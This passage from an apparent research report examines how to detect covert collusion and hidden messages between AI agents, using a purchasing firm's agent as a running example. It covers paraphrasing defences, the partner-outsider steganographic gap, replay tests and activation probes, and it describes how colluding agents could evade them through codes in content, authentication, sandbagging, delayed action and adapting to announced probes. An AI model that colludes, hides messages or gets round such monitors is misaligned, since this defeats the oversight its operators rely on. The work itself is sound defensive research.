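Another way to rule out lost meaning is to count only the messages whose facts survived rewording. Dineen and colleagues judged that 28 of their 160 reworded messages kept their facts. The receiver had read all 28 originals correctly but read only 12 of the reworded versions correctly. That is 43%, close to the 45% for all messages, so lost facts don't explain the fall in accuracy. However, this check discarded more than four fifths of the messages.

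The purchasing firm can get clean messages from a fresh copy of the model that handles the same deliveries without the agent's notes. These messages should cover the same subjects as the agent's, since careless rewording does more damage to an order for exact quantities than to a polite reminder. The firm also needs to measure coordination in two ways, by how often deliveries go wrong and by how often the former partners do what a coalition would want, such as staying out of a tender in which the firm bids. If the rewording breaks a code about tenders, the partners' bids should change while deliveries continue as before. If deliveries also start to go wrong, lost meaning becomes a more likely explanation for the change.

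With one tender a week, such a test can take more than a year. Suppose the firm randomly chooses the weeks in which it rewords the mail, and the partners stay out of the tender in eight of ten ordinary weeks and five of ten reworded weeks. A difference at least this large in the same direction would arise by chance about 17% of the time. With the same rates over 30 weeks of each kind, the probability falls below 2%. The agents could meanwhile learn to communicate through the paraphraser, which would shrink the difference the firm is trying to measure. If a former partner's owner cooperates, the firm can replay both versions of each message to copies of that partner within a day, and can then add an outsider to the comparison.

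### Choosing a paraphraser and checking its work

The paraphraser must not have the coalition's files or any other secret that the agents share. It should preferably also be a different model from the agent, because a copy could have learned the same convention in training. This is not strictly required, since Dineen and colleagues used another instance of the model that both agents ran on, and its paraphrasing still disrupted most of the established communication.

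Rewording messages with a weaker model, as Roger and Greenblatt recommend, lowers the risk that the paraphraser recognises a code and keeps it. The loss of quality depends on the task. In their tests, GPT-3.5 preserved almost all of GPT-4's advantage when it reworded GPT-4's answers to mathematics questions, but rewording reduced measured quality by 8% on general requests. Roger and Greenblatt warn that the loss could grow if models become so good at hiding messages that only very weak ones can be trusted.

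How strongly to reword depends on the purpose. In the loan experiment, gentle rewording made 27% to 54% of adjacent word pairs new, and aggressive rewording made 68% to 84% new. To block a code, the firm will probably want aggressive rewording, because a paraphraser that copies whole phrases also copies any code inside them. To test for a code, it makes sense to try both. If gentle rewording that keeps the facts intact already reduces coordination, as it did with the code in the sentence structure, the drop is unlikely to be due to lost meaning.

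Each reworded message then has to be checked before it is sent. A program can compare every time, quantity, unit and name with the original and reject a message that doesn't match. This would catch annual expenses that have become monthly, but it would miss subtler changes. In 45 of the 160 rewrites that Dineen and colleagues examined, security logs that were available or awaiting review became logs under active review. The sender had not said that a review was under way, and a similar change in a commercial letter could cause a dispute. An employee would need about half an hour a week to read both versions of the purchasing agent's 40 messages.

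The agent should not approve the rewording, because it would learn which of its phrases survive and could object to any change that breaks a code. A program that checks whether the rewording keeps certain details, such as the exact number of pallets, will also preserve any signal hidden in them. The firm should therefore take such figures from its own stock records and let the agent write only the surrounding text.

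A paraphraser can also reveal a hidden message. Anwar and colleagues worked with a model that had learned to reason about coin flips in code words, and trained a small paraphraser to make its text as useful to an outsider as to the model. The paraphrased text was almost as useful to the outsider, and the original model could still use it. A monitor could then read the hidden content instead of guessing whether there was any. But the training needs a reader that knows the code and answers honestly, and the only possible candidate the purchasing firm controls is the agent it suspects.

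## Comparing how a partner and an outsider react

A hidden message is useful only if somebody acts on it, so the evidence may lie in how the recipient reacts. Suppose a former partner stays out of a tender because the purchasing agent ended a message with "Thanks". The partner's decision depends on that word, even though no monitor could find anything odd about it. A principal can test for this by giving the same message to the intended partner and to an outsider, an agent of similar ability that lacks the shared secret, and comparing their reactions. Perfect security in Cachin's sense doesn't prevent this, because it guarantees only that the messages look normal, and the partner can still react to them.

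### The steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues express the difference between the two readers as a number. The principal chooses a question with a known answer $Y$, such as whether the firm will bid in the next tender, and some background information $X$ that both readers receive. For a reader $r$, let $U_r(Y\mid X)$ be the best average score it can reach from the background alone, and $U_r(Y\mid X,Z)$ the best it can reach when it also has the message $Z$. The message is then worth

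$$I_r = U_r(Y\mid X,Z) - U_r(Y\mid X)$$

to that reader, and the steganographic gap is

$$\Delta = I_{\text{partner}} - I_{\text{outsider}}.$$

Dividing $\Delta$ by $I_{\text{partner}}$ gives the normalised gap, the share of the message's value that only the partner can use.

Suppose a former partner predicts the firm's bids correctly 50% of the time without the message and 90% of the time with it, while an outsider improves from 50% to 60%. The partner gains 40 percentage points and the outsider gains 10, so the gap is 30 points and the normalised gap is 0.75. The outsider's gain comes from information that anyone can get from the message, perhaps that the firm is short of pallets. The partner's existing knowledge doesn't create a gap by itself, because if the partner already predicts 70% of the bids from long experience and the message doesn't improve on that, its gain is zero.

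The gap measures how useful the hidden information is, not how much of it there is, so one hidden bit can produce a large gap if a decision depends on it. The method is therefore strongest on short, valuable secrets, where tests of the text are weakest. But a long hidden text that doesn't help answer the question leaves the gap at zero.

In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained three versions of a small model to keep track of a coin through a series of flips. The first reasoned in plain words, the second wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and the third had two codewords for each side. Reading its own reasoning raised the third version's accuracy by 52 percentage points. The same text raised the accuracy of the second version, which knew two of the four codewords, by 37 points and that of the first by about four, so the normalised gaps were 0.29 and 0.92. When the first version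 read the *second* version's text, which also contained two codewords the reader didn't know, the gap was 0.70 rather than 0.29. Counting unknown words is therefore a poor substitute for testing what the outsider can do with the text.

The researchers also measured the gap for the six loan-summary codes they had used to test rewording. The partner was the model that had learned the code, and the outsider was the model from the control with clean summaries, which had never learned one. The table gives the partner's lead over the outsider in percentage points.

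| Location of the code | Original text | After gentle rewording | After aggressive rewording |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Formatting, first code | 52 | 51 | 13 |
| Formatting, second code | 34 | 29 | 8 |
| Word choice | 28 | 12 | −32 |
| Sentence structure | 27 | −23 | −21 |
| Content, first code | 48 | 47 | 42 |
| Content, second code | 28 | 29 | 30 |

With the original text, every code produced a clear gap between the partner's reaction and the outsider's, even the two codes carried in the content, which rewording had barely affected. The numbers are negative where the partner still relied on the code after rewording and was misled.

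### The right question and the right outsider

The gap depends on the question. Anwar and colleagues enciphered the words of some mathematical reasoning but left the digits alone. The gap stayed near zero when the question was about the problem's solution, because the digits were enough to answer it. But it rose sharply as they enciphered more words when the question was whether the text contained a remark about being evaluated. Likewise, if the purchasing firm asks only about its highest price, it won't notice that its agent is revealing upcoming shortages.

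Asking more questions can only help, but Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of questions, there is a possible secret that none of them would detect. Such a secret has to be useless for answering any question on the list. If a firm's list covers the decisions on which it could lose the most money, its agent can therefore stay hidden only by sending information that doesn't help with those decisions.

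The background information can also be incomplete. Suppose a coded message means "we'll do the same as last time", and the firm bids in half of all tenders without any pattern. The message is useless to a reader that doesn't know what happened last time. If the background omits the previous result, neither reader can use the message, so the gap is zero even though the real partner would have understood it.

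A weak outsider causes the opposite error, a gap in accuracy when nothing is hidden. In an example from the paper, a competent reader of a noisy but completely open signal guesses right 69% of the time, while a reader that always gives the same answer is right half the time, a gap of 19 points. A similar problem inflated the first number in the table. The outsider had learned from short lists, and when given long analytical summaries, it accepted applicants regardless of their finances. After the researchers had it rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose from 47.8% to 65.2%, which would reduce the gap from 52 points to about 35.

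The gap should disappear when an outsider breaks the code. When Anwar and colleagues made outsiders reason for longer about the coin flips, the outsiders worked out more often what "Sun" and "Moon" meant, and the gap shrank. In another loan experiment, a model had learned to signal its decision by a positive or negative tone. An untrained copy read the tone as well as the partner did. Both were right about 88% of the time, so there was no positive gap. A monitor could have read that signal too. A message can therefore contain a signal even when the gap is zero, if the outsider can use it as well as the partner.

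The bigger practical difficulty for a principal is getting a partner to take the test. In these experiments, the sender and the partner were the same model, which had no reason to hide what it understood, but a former partner belongs to another firm and might deliberately answer badly.

### Watching what the reader does next

Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, avoids the question altogether and looks at the reader's own next decision. If a message contains a code in its wording, rewording it should change what the partner does. An outsider in the same position should do the same as before, because the meaning hasn't changed. The test needs logs of the prompts that the partner received, and it works as follows:

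1. Take a logged prompt that contains the speaker's message, give it to a fresh instance of the partner's model, and collect five replies. Then collect five more replies to the same prompt.
2. Have a paraphraser reword the message, leave the rest of the prompt alone, and collect another five replies.
3. Sort the replies into a few actions, such as lowering a price, holding it, raising it or withdrawing the offer.
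4. Measure how far the actions after rewording differ from the first five.
5. Subtract the difference between the two sets of replies to the unchanged prompt, which is noise.
6. Delete the partner's private instruction, memory and notes from the prompt. The same model is now an outsider. Repeat the steps and subtract its result from the partner's.

The measure of difference is the total variation distance. If $p(a)$ and $q(a)$ are the shares of replies that choose action $a$ under two versions of the prompt, then

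$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a |p(a)-q(a)|.$$

The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the replies to the two versions have no action in common. Suppose the partner holds its price in all five replies to the original message, but after the rewording holds it in only two and lowers it in the other three. The distance is 0.6. If the partner holds its price in four of the five extra replies to the original, the noise is 0.2, and subtracting it leaves 0.4. If the outsider's distance and noise are both 0.2, its result is 0, and the final score for this message is 0.4.

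Random variation in a reader's replies is too large to ignore. A reader that chooses between two actions by tossing a coin produces an average distance of about 0.25 between two sets of five replies to the same prompt. Without step 5, an erratic partner would look like a colluding one. Step 6 reduces the error introduced by the paraphraser. If the paraphraser accidentally drops a fact, both readers should react to the loss, so most of the effect cancels.

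### Five kinds of market

Denamganaï tried the test in a simulated auction where three sellers, who valued each lot at 80, traded with three buyers, who valued it at 100. Each market lasted ten hours, and each seller could send the other sellers one message an hour. All six traders ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash.

One seller's messages came from a script of eight short remarks about the market. Each remark had two versions with the same meaning, one starting with S and one with L, and the script picked the letter at random. In the markets with a code, a second seller, the partner, had private instructions to hold its price after an S and lower it after an L.

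The experiment had five conditions with ten markets each. In the first, nobody colluded. In the other four, the pair's bonus depended on their joint profit. Their messages were neutral in the second condition, and in the third the speaker openly stated what it would do with its own price. In the fourth they used the code, and in the fifth they used the code while the speaker also stated an intention, which sometimes agreed with the letter and sometimes contradicted it. For comparison, a language model judged whether each market contained collusion, once from the speaker's messages alone and once from all sellers' messages.

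| Market | Partner minus outsider (95% interval) | Flagged from the speaker's messages | Flagged from all sellers' messages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No collusion | −0.015 (−0.086 to 0.042) | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Joint reward, neutral messages | −0.012 (−0.126 to 0.095) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Joint reward, stated intention | −0.100 (−0.224 to 0.000) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Code | 0.590 (0.411 to 0.748) | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
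| Code, intention agrees | 0.480 (0.317 to 0.640) | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Code, intention contradicts | 0.525 (0.298 to 0.737) | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The last two rows cover different hours of the same ten markets. The score was between 0.48 and 0.59 with a code and between −0.10 and −0.01 without one. In an earlier run with the code, the partner's own score was 0.615 and the outsider's was exactly zero, so the effect came entirely from the partner.

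From the speaker's messages alone, the language model flagged none of the 50 markets. From all the messages, it flagged nine of the ten markets in which nobody had an instruction to collude, but only six of the ten with the code alone. It never named the guilty pair. Its nine false alarms were arguably not false, because the sellers without a script talked openly about price floors, but they would not have helped a principal find a private channel.

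The outsider might have scored zero because it ignored the speaker. To check this, Denamganaï compared its replies to the actual message with its replies to four other messages the speaker could have sent. Where the speaker stated an intention, the outsider did react to the content, by 0.052, though the interval from 0.003 to 0.104 only just excludes zero. The scores might also be low because the outsider raised its price in 89% of its replies to unchanged messages, which left it little room to react. Classifying each reply against the reader's own usual price, instead of its previous price, gives it more room. The scores were then between 0.39 and 0.64 with a code and between −0.05 and 0.05 without one, so the result holds.

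The replays were also faithful. The most frequent reply to an unchanged prompt matched the logged action in 66 of 79 turns in the earlier markets and 141 of 154 in the later ones. A judge model rated 231 of 240 rewordings as keeping the meaning. But it was the same model that wrote the rewordings, and in a preliminary test it recognised only 13 of 16 pairs with the same meaning.

This was an easy case for the test because the partner had been told what the letters meant, rewording almost always changed the first letter, and a script wrote the speaker's messages. The result shows that the test can find a code that a partner follows faithfully, but not how well it would find a code that agents developed themselves or follow only occasionally.

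### Replaying the purchasing agent's mail

Nobody has tried this method on separated agents, so what follows is inference. The purchasing firm can replay its own agent's prompts, but it can't replay those of the former partners unless their owners cooperate. It can therefore test whether its agent still reacts to the exact wording of incoming mail from the former partners. The outsider is a fresh copy of the model with the same instructions, stock figures and supplier data, but without the agent's notes and memories from the coalition.

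The firm should choose prompts that led to a decision with money at stake, such as whether to bid and at what price. It must run them in a closed environment so that no replayed decision turns into a real order. With 40 messages and 15 replies to each, the test takes 600 short runs per reader, or 1,200 for both, which the firm could finish in a day.

An average over all messages can hide an occasional signal. If one message in 40 contains a code and the agent's reaction to it is 0.6, the average is 0.015, the same size as the scores in the markets without a code. It's better to test only the few messages that arrived shortly before a tender and collect 100 replies to each version instead of five. For the coin-tossing reader, the extra replies reduce the noise from about 0.25 to 0.06. The firm should also use several rewordings of each message, because collecting more replies to a single rewording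 can't correct for a quirk in its wording.

A positive score may have an innocent cause. Agents that have worked together for a year develop shorthand, and "the usual arrangement for dock two" may mean something precise to an agent with notes but nothing to a fresh copy. If the paraphraser changes it to "the normal procedure at the second dock", the agent may hesitate while the outsider carries on. The firm can estimate this effect by paraphrasing mail from companies that were never in the coalition but have an equally long history with the agent. If the agent reacts as strongly to those changes, shorthand is the more likely explanation. A reaction that occurs only with former partners, and only in decisions about tenders, is much harder to explain as shorthand.

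To test the outgoing messages, the firm needs a reader that knows the code, and the suspected agent itself may serve as one. The firm could remove its highest price from a copy of the agent's memory, leave the old notes in place, show this copy the agent's outgoing messages, and ask it to estimate the price. It would give the same task to a fresh copy without the notes. If the copy with the notes does much better, the messages contain information about the price that only a reader with those notes can use. The difference in accuracy is the steganographic gap, with the agent standing in for its partner, much as in the experiments by Anwar and colleagues. The test fails if only the partner has the decoding key. The firm must also check that the notes themselves don't reveal the price, for example through a record of last month's offers. It could catch most such leaks by comparing the two copies'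 guesses before they see the messages.

### When the outsider knows the code too

Removing the notes turns a copy into an outsider only if the code is in the notes. If the code is in the weights, the copy still reacts to the wording as the agent does, and the difference between their reactions is zero.

The firm would still have a clue if it looked at the two results separately. Suppose the agent and its fresh copy both score 0.5. The difference is zero, but it is still remarkable that a fresh copy changes its bids when somebody rewords a sentence without changing its meaning. Either the model is oversensitive to wording in general, which the firm could check using mail from other companies, or the weights contain a response to the former partners' style.

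If training has changed the model's weights since before the coalition, a copy from that time would be a better outsider. Otherwise the firm needs a model from another provider. Denamganaï proposes a series of three outsiders to find out where a convention is stored, but has tested only the first, basic one. The second gets a summary of the pair's past messages, and the third is another provider's model. If the difference between the partner's and the outsider's reactions disappears with the second outsider, the convention came from the shared history. If the difference grows with the third, the weights contributed. If it stays the same throughout, the private channel is the likely source.

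Results from Anwar and colleagues suggest that models share more with related models than with others. They trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher and asked several outsiders to extract a secret from it. Outsiders based on GPT-4.1 extracted more of the secret, relative to the trained model, than those based on GPT-5. A shared way of processing text could explain this, but the researchers mention that stricter safeguards in the newer models could too.

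An outsider that runs on a different model is harder to compare with the agent. It may bid higher, rely less on what competitors say, or react to small changes of tone that don't affect the agent's model. Steps 4 and 5 compare each reader with itself, which removes a constant difference in behaviour but not a difference in sensitivity. If the agent naturally reacts to wording and the new outsider doesn't, the score is positive even when there is no code. The firm can measure how strongly each model reacts to rewording in mail from uninvolved companies and subtract that first. It can also use several outsiders, as Anwar and colleagues recommend. If the gap appears with every capable outsider, it is unlikely to come from the quirks of one model.

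### Codes in the meaning

Codes hidden in an agent's choice of what to write survive rewording, so the replay test can't find them. Denamganaï shows that with a perfect paraphraser, the score for these codes is exactly zero.

The steganographic gap doesn't have this blind spot, as the two content codes in the loan summaries showed, but the firm has to guess the right question. The firm could also change a message's meaning deliberately and watch a decision that shouldn't depend on it. If a former partner asked for a delivery on Tuesday, when Wednesday was also free, the firm could change the day in the replay and see whether the agent changes its *bid* as well as its booking. The outsider's reaction to the same change shows how much of the agent's reaction has an ordinary reason, such as a delivery that would arrive too late for the tender. This variation is an inference from the check on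 the outsider's attention described above, which also compared different messages. Denamganaï points out a weakness of that check that also applies here. In a market, a reader's reaction depends on trust as well as understanding, so an agent that has learned to believe its former partners will react more than a stranger to their honest news.

### Partners that authenticate each other

Schroeder de Witt objects that agents may learn to authenticate their messages, which would stop an overseer from posing as a partner. Agents may not need cryptography for this, because Kaushik and colleagues found that some models can recognise a partner during ordinary public conversation about work. Denamganaï accepts that agents which expect somebody to tamper with their messages could defeat the replay test this way.

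The objection is decisive against forged messages. If the firm writes a letter in the name of a former partner to see whether its agent responds to a secret offer, an agent that can spot the forgery will behave properly. A replay is different, because one of the two versions is the genuine message, unchanged. If the agent trusts the original and distrusts the reworded version, it acts on the code only in the original, and the test measures that difference. Authentication of this kind should therefore make the agent more sensitive to rewording.

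Rewording can also make an honest agent look guilty. If the warehouse partners sign their mail to prevent fraud, rewording a message breaks its signature, and a careful agent will refuse the reworded booking. The firm would have to remove the signatures from both versions, or tell both readers that a separate program has verified them.

The replay fails if the agent can tell that even the unchanged message isn't live, because it will then behave innocently with both versions. One sign of this is that its replies to the unchanged prompt no longer match the logged action. In the simulated markets, replies matched the logged action in more than four turns out of five. If the agent reproduces its logged decisions after mail from other companies but not after mail from former partners, the firm should suspect that the replay is flawed or that the agent has noticed it.

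### Agents that expect to be tested

An agent that suspects it is being tested may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A direct question about the firm's highest price is easy to recognise as a test. Anwar and colleagues reply that ignoring the message would be conspicuous. To avoid suspicion, the agent would have to do about as well as the outsider, whose ability it doesn't know. The principal can make this harder by keeping the outsider's identity secret or using several outsiders at once. This approach has not been tested against a capable agent.

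An agent is less able to detect a test that replays a logged prompt. A fresh instance of the model receives the same text as the original, so nothing in its input distinguishes the replay from the real occasion. If it behaves innocently whenever a prompt could be a replay, it must also do so on the real occasion, which means it has stopped using the code. The replay has to be exact for this to hold. The firm must record the answers of every tool the agent consulted, including the time, and return them unchanged, or the agent may notice that the message is from an earlier week.

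An agent that waits before acting on a message is harder to catch, because both measures look only at decisions that follow soon after the message. If a former partner sends a signal in March about a tender in June, replaying the March prompt up to the next booking will show nothing. The firm could also compare the notes the agent writes after the original message with those it writes after the reworded one, but a coded note is as hard to recognise as a coded letter. Schroeder de Witt asks whether the effects of secret communication become visible in time to prevent harm. In this case they wouldn't, because the replay would have to include the June bid to expose the code, and the firm can only log that bid once the agent has made it.

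## Reading the agent's internal activations

A replay test can miss an agent that waits before acting on a signal. While the agent waits, its model may still represent the plan internally, even when it is writing about pallets. An activation probe is a small classifier that checks for signs of such a plan in the model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes at each layer as it reads and writes. If the purchasing firm rents the model, the provider would have to run the probe.

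### Training and scoring a probe

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces probes to diagnostic experiments on what information a simple classifier can find in a model's internal states. Researchers later adapted probes for safety monitoring.

Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, trained probes to recognise collusion. They ran discussions in which two of four agents had secret instructions to collude, and recorded each agent's activations at the last token of its public messages. In Qwen3-32B, one of the models they used, a layer produces 5,120 numbers per token. The researchers rescaled each number to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that the rescaled activations $z$ come from a colluder:

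$$P(\text{colluder}\mid z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot z+b)}}.$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to fit the known colluders and honest agents. Dividing $w$ by its length gives a direction $d$, and an agent's score is how far its activations lie along that direction:

$$s = z\cdot d.$$

If a layer had only two activations, the direction might be (0.8, 0.6). An agent with rescaled activations of (1.5, −0.5) would score 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.9. A high score means only that the agent's activations resemble those of the colluders in the training data. If those colluders differed from the honest agents in several ways, the probe may have learned any of those differences.

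### Combining the scores of several agents

Six agents can form 57 groups of two or more, and a monitor usually doesn't know which group to suspect. Rose and colleagues compared five ways of turning the agents' activations into one number for the whole group.

Peak Suspicion is the highest individual score. Deception Split is based on the assumption that two of four agents collude, and is the average of the two higher scores minus the average of the two lower ones. If the scores are 2.0, 1.8, 0.2 and 0.0, the peak is 2.0 and the split is 1.8. If they are 2.0, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1, the peak is still 2.0, but the split is only 1.1 because the second agent in the assumed pair has a low score.

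The other three are less closely tied to statistical theory. The Asymmetry Probe feeds the variance, range, mean and split of the scores to a second classifier. Sorted Concatenation gives a classifier the activations of all four agents, ordered by score. Activation Alignment measures how similar the agents' activations are to each other, without using the scores.

Peak Suspicion and Deception Split are both generalised likelihood-ratio tests if the scores are independent and normally distributed. Such a test compares how well the scores fit the most suspicious possible group with how well they fit a group with no colluders. Peak Suspicion is the right test if only one colluder's score is raised, and Deception Split is the right test if two colluders' scores are raised equally. According to Rose and colleagues, no test is known to be best in every case, because the best choice depends on how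 many agents collude and how strongly the collusion shows.

A monitor can also search over group sizes. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, by Mohsin and Rahman, uses a scan statistic that compares every possible group $C$ with the remaining agents:

$$S(C)=\frac{\bar{x}_C-\bar{x}_{\text{rest}}}{\sqrt{1/|C|+1/|\text{rest}|}}.$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is an average score and $|C|$ is the number of agents in the group. For any given size, the most suspicious group consists of the highest-scoring agents, so a scan of six agents takes only five comparisons. In the first example above, the scan gives 1.8 for the top two agents and about 1.15 for either the top agent alone or the top three, so it selects the pair.

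### What NARCBench found

Rose and colleagues tested these methods on NARCBench, a set of simulated tasks in three tiers. The Core tier has 50 committee discussions from 17 fields, such as medicine and finance, each run once with two colluders and once without any. The colluders first agree privately on how to push the worse of two options. The researchers removed runs in which the colluders didn't coordinate or vote as instructed, which left 36 collusive discussions for training.

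The other two tiers test whether a probe trained on committees works elsewhere. The Transfer tier has 72 runs in six settings, including code review, stock recommendations and news writing. The Stego tier has 20 blackjack games with a card-counting pair and 20 without. In each collusive game, one agent tracks the cards and uses casual table talk to signal how much its partner should bet, in a code the two invented beforehand. In one game, a complaint about the weather meant that the partner should sit out.

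The table gives the AUROC of the best and worst of the five methods for each of the four open-weight models.

| Model | Blackjack, best | Blackjack, worst | Transfer, best | Transfer, worst |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

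In blackjack, the best method for each model scored 0.99 to 1.00, but a principal has to choose a method before it knows the answer. Activation Alignment was the best method for GPT-OSS in blackjack, at 0.99, but it did no better than guessing for Qwen on the Transfer tier. The Transfer results for GPT-OSS cover only three of the six settings because the other three produced no usable collusion.

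At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best method caught 38% of the collusive Transfer runs with Llama. That threshold is uncertain because, as Mohsin and Rahman point out, each tier has at most 36 honest runs, so a single false alarm already puts the rate above 1%.

In blackjack, language models that judged only the table talk did much worse unless they knew what to look for. A Qwen3-32B judge flagged one of the 20 collusive games, and three after the researchers had described the threat. Without a description, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all 40 games, including the honest ones. With a description, it flagged 19 collusive games and nine honest ones. It sorted all 40 correctly when it also had examples of card counting with other codes. With examples from the Core tier, which the probes had trained on, it caught 11 collusive games without a false alarm. The text therefore contained evidence of collusion,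 but finding it took a strong judge and a good idea of the scheme.

The probes seem to have reacted to the attempt to collude, or to the instruction to attempt it, rather than to a successful message. In nine of the 20 collusive games, the correlation between the partner's bets and the card count was below 0.5, and in three of those nine it was negative. The researchers kept these games because the pair was still trying to collude, and the probes had a nearly perfect AUROC even with them included.

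### Collusion that nobody instructed

Separated agents may have no instruction to collude, so Rose and colleagues' tests of uninstructed collusion are closer to the purchasing case. In one environment, two agents had to accept or reject each other's work, but a software fault kept them from sending enough information to check it properly. The researchers counted at least one agent as colluding in 229 of 480 rounds. Claude Sonnet 5 read the agents' justifications and reflections and found collusion expressed in only two of those rounds.

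Sorted Concatenation reached an AUROC of 0.73 on these episodes and Activation Alignment reached 0.64, while the other three methods were at chance. Rose and colleagues leave open whether the agents colluded deliberately or judged badly. If many judged badly, a perfect collusion probe should not flag those cases.

The researchers also recreated part of the July message-board incident with GPT-OSS-120b. In 1,152 runs with four agents each, only four agents posted a solution for others to use. The probe's AUROCs ranged from 0.55 to 0.74, but they are hard to interpret because there were so few positive cases and the probe was transferred from a different model.

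In another test of uninstructed collusion, Mohsin and Rahman applied their own probe without retraining, and it scored 0.50. A simple classifier based on word counts reached 0.89, because the agents in those episodes discussed their collusion openly.

### Receiving an instruction or following it

In NARCBench, every colluder was instructed to collude and no honest agent was, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. Rose and colleagues tried to prevent this by varying the wording and keeping the instruction out of the final request, which was identical for all agents. But the instruction remained in the colluders' system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of their input), and a model's activations depend on everything earlier in its input. They also trained a control probe to separate two random halves of the honest agents, and it failed, as expected. But neither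 half had been instructed to collude, so this control can't show whether the main probe was detecting the instruction.

Mohsin and Rahman tested this by adding refusers, agents that received the same collusion instruction and private invitation, plus a note that they had decided not to take part. They then refused in the private channel. Most of the experiments used Qwen3-14B agents in committees of three to eight.

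A probe trained with Rose and colleagues' method distinguished colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.46, which is no better than guessing. AcMAS, another published method, flags agents whose activations differ from normal ones. It also did no better than guessing, as Mohsin and Rahman's version flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

A probe trained with refusers among the honest examples separated the two groups perfectly, but most of its signal came from the prompt. When the researchers removed the instruction and the private messages from the agents' input and scored the same public messages again, the AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. Code review and two other models gave 0.75 to 0.80 in this test, so some signal remained.

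The same probe also flagged 59% of the runs in which colluders had received the instruction but neither made a private deal nor voted for the target, compared with 90% of the runs in which they acted on it.

Mohsin and Rahman also trained a second probe to look for the decision itself. They gave agents identical prompts that let them choose whether to join, then trained the probe to distinguish the agents that joined from those that refused. Because both groups had read the same prompt, the probe could not tell them apart by recognising the instruction. The table compares the two probes.

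| Comparison | Probe trained on instructed colluders | Probe trained on free choices |
|---|---:|---:|
| Colluders and refusers, full prompt | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Colluders and refusers, instruction removed | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Agents that chose to join and agents that chose to refuse | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Goal trained into the weights and honest training | 0.995 | 0.93 |

The 0.73 result is the best evidence that the activations contain the decision as well as the instruction. But when the free-choice probe was used to monitor a whole committee, it caught only 45% of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%, so a negative result is weak evidence that there was no attempt. Training it on more agents that had joined didn't help. Its worst false alarms came from honest agents that coordinated in private, so it seems to be partly detecting private agreement of any kind.

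In another experiment, Mohsin and Rahman changed the activations while the agents were writing. Erasing the first probe's direction reduced the share of collusion attempts that succeeded from 41% to 26%. Erasing a random direction made no such difference. Adding the probe's direction to agents that refused to collude did not make them collude. The researchers suggest that the direction mainly represents holding a collusive goal that the agent has not refused, and to a lesser extent the decision to act.

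### A checklist for testing a probe

Mohsin and Rahman turn their controls into a checklist for any collusion monitor. The last column, which adapts the checklist to the purchasing firm, is an inference.

| Control | Mistake it exposes | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|
| Score before the outcome, and include failed attempts | The monitor reads the result | Score messages before the tender closes |
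| Include agents that received the instruction and refused | It recognises who received the instruction | Include agents that remember the coalition but serve only the firm |
| Remove the instruction and score again | It reads the instruction or a note of refusal | Remove the coalition notes and score the same messages |
| Compare different decisions under the same prompt | It reads the prompt | Give several copies the same notes and let each choose |
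| Try a classifier that uses only length, position and similar features | Surface features give the answer away | Check whether message length or timing works as well |
| Measure what the best reader of the public messages could find | A text monitor looks weak because the text has no evidence | Check how many planted cases show anything in the mail |
| Test a goal that no instruction mentions | It recognises only instructions | Train a test copy to favour former partners and give it a normal prompt |
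| Report recall at false-alarm rates of 1% and 0.1%, with enough honest cases | A good AUROC hides a useless alarm | Collect thousands of honest messages for the stricter rate |
| Set the threshold on new wordings and tasks | The promised false-alarm rate doesn't hold | Set it again whenever the agent's instructions change |

Several of these mistakes can make a useless monitor look excellent. A rule that flagged any committee with a vote for the target had an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote but detected nothing before it. A classifier that used only message length, speaking position, message count and committee size scored 0.88 when distinguishing colluders from ordinary honest agents, but 0.54 when distinguishing them from refusers.

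The comparison with text monitors was also less impressive than it looked. In 57% of the committee attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. The researchers' best monitor of public positions therefore had little text to analyze, and it caught only 5% of all attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate.

Thresholds didn't carry over well between tasks. When Mohsin and Rahman moved a probe between the committee and code-review tasks without adjusting it, a threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate produced 2.5% in one direction and 4% in the other. Recalibrating the threshold requires only honest examples from the new task.

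### When agents know about the probe

In *You Can't Escape Your Own Activations*, Das, Ponde and colleagues (2026) warned colluding agents that a probe was monitoring them. According to Rose and colleagues, the probe still ranked most colluders above honest agents, but its recall at a fixed threshold could drop sharply. Rose and colleagues got a similar ranking result when they told agents that they were being evaluated, with the AUROC of Deception Split, averaged over the Transfer and Stego tiers, falling from 0.89 to 0.82.

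Mohsin and Rahman kept their probe's threshold fixed and found that its recall fell from 0.87 to 0.71 when they warned all agents, and to 0.55 when they also told the colluders to evade it. False alarms also almost disappeared. The scores of honest and colluding agents had mostly shifted down together, so a lower threshold recovered much of the lost recall.

The purchasing firm should therefore test its honest comparison agents with and without a warning. If the separated agent has read a policy that mentions activation monitoring, a threshold set using agents that know nothing about the monitoring would be too high. These experiments covered only agents prompted to evade the probe. An agent trained against the probe could be much harder to catch.

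### Testing only one side

The purchasing firm can read at most its own agent's activations, so it cannot use most of the group statistics. Deception Split, the Asymmetry Probe, Sorted Concatenation and Activation Alignment all need data from several agents. With only one agent, Peak Suspicion is that agent's own score, which the firm can still compare with a threshold.

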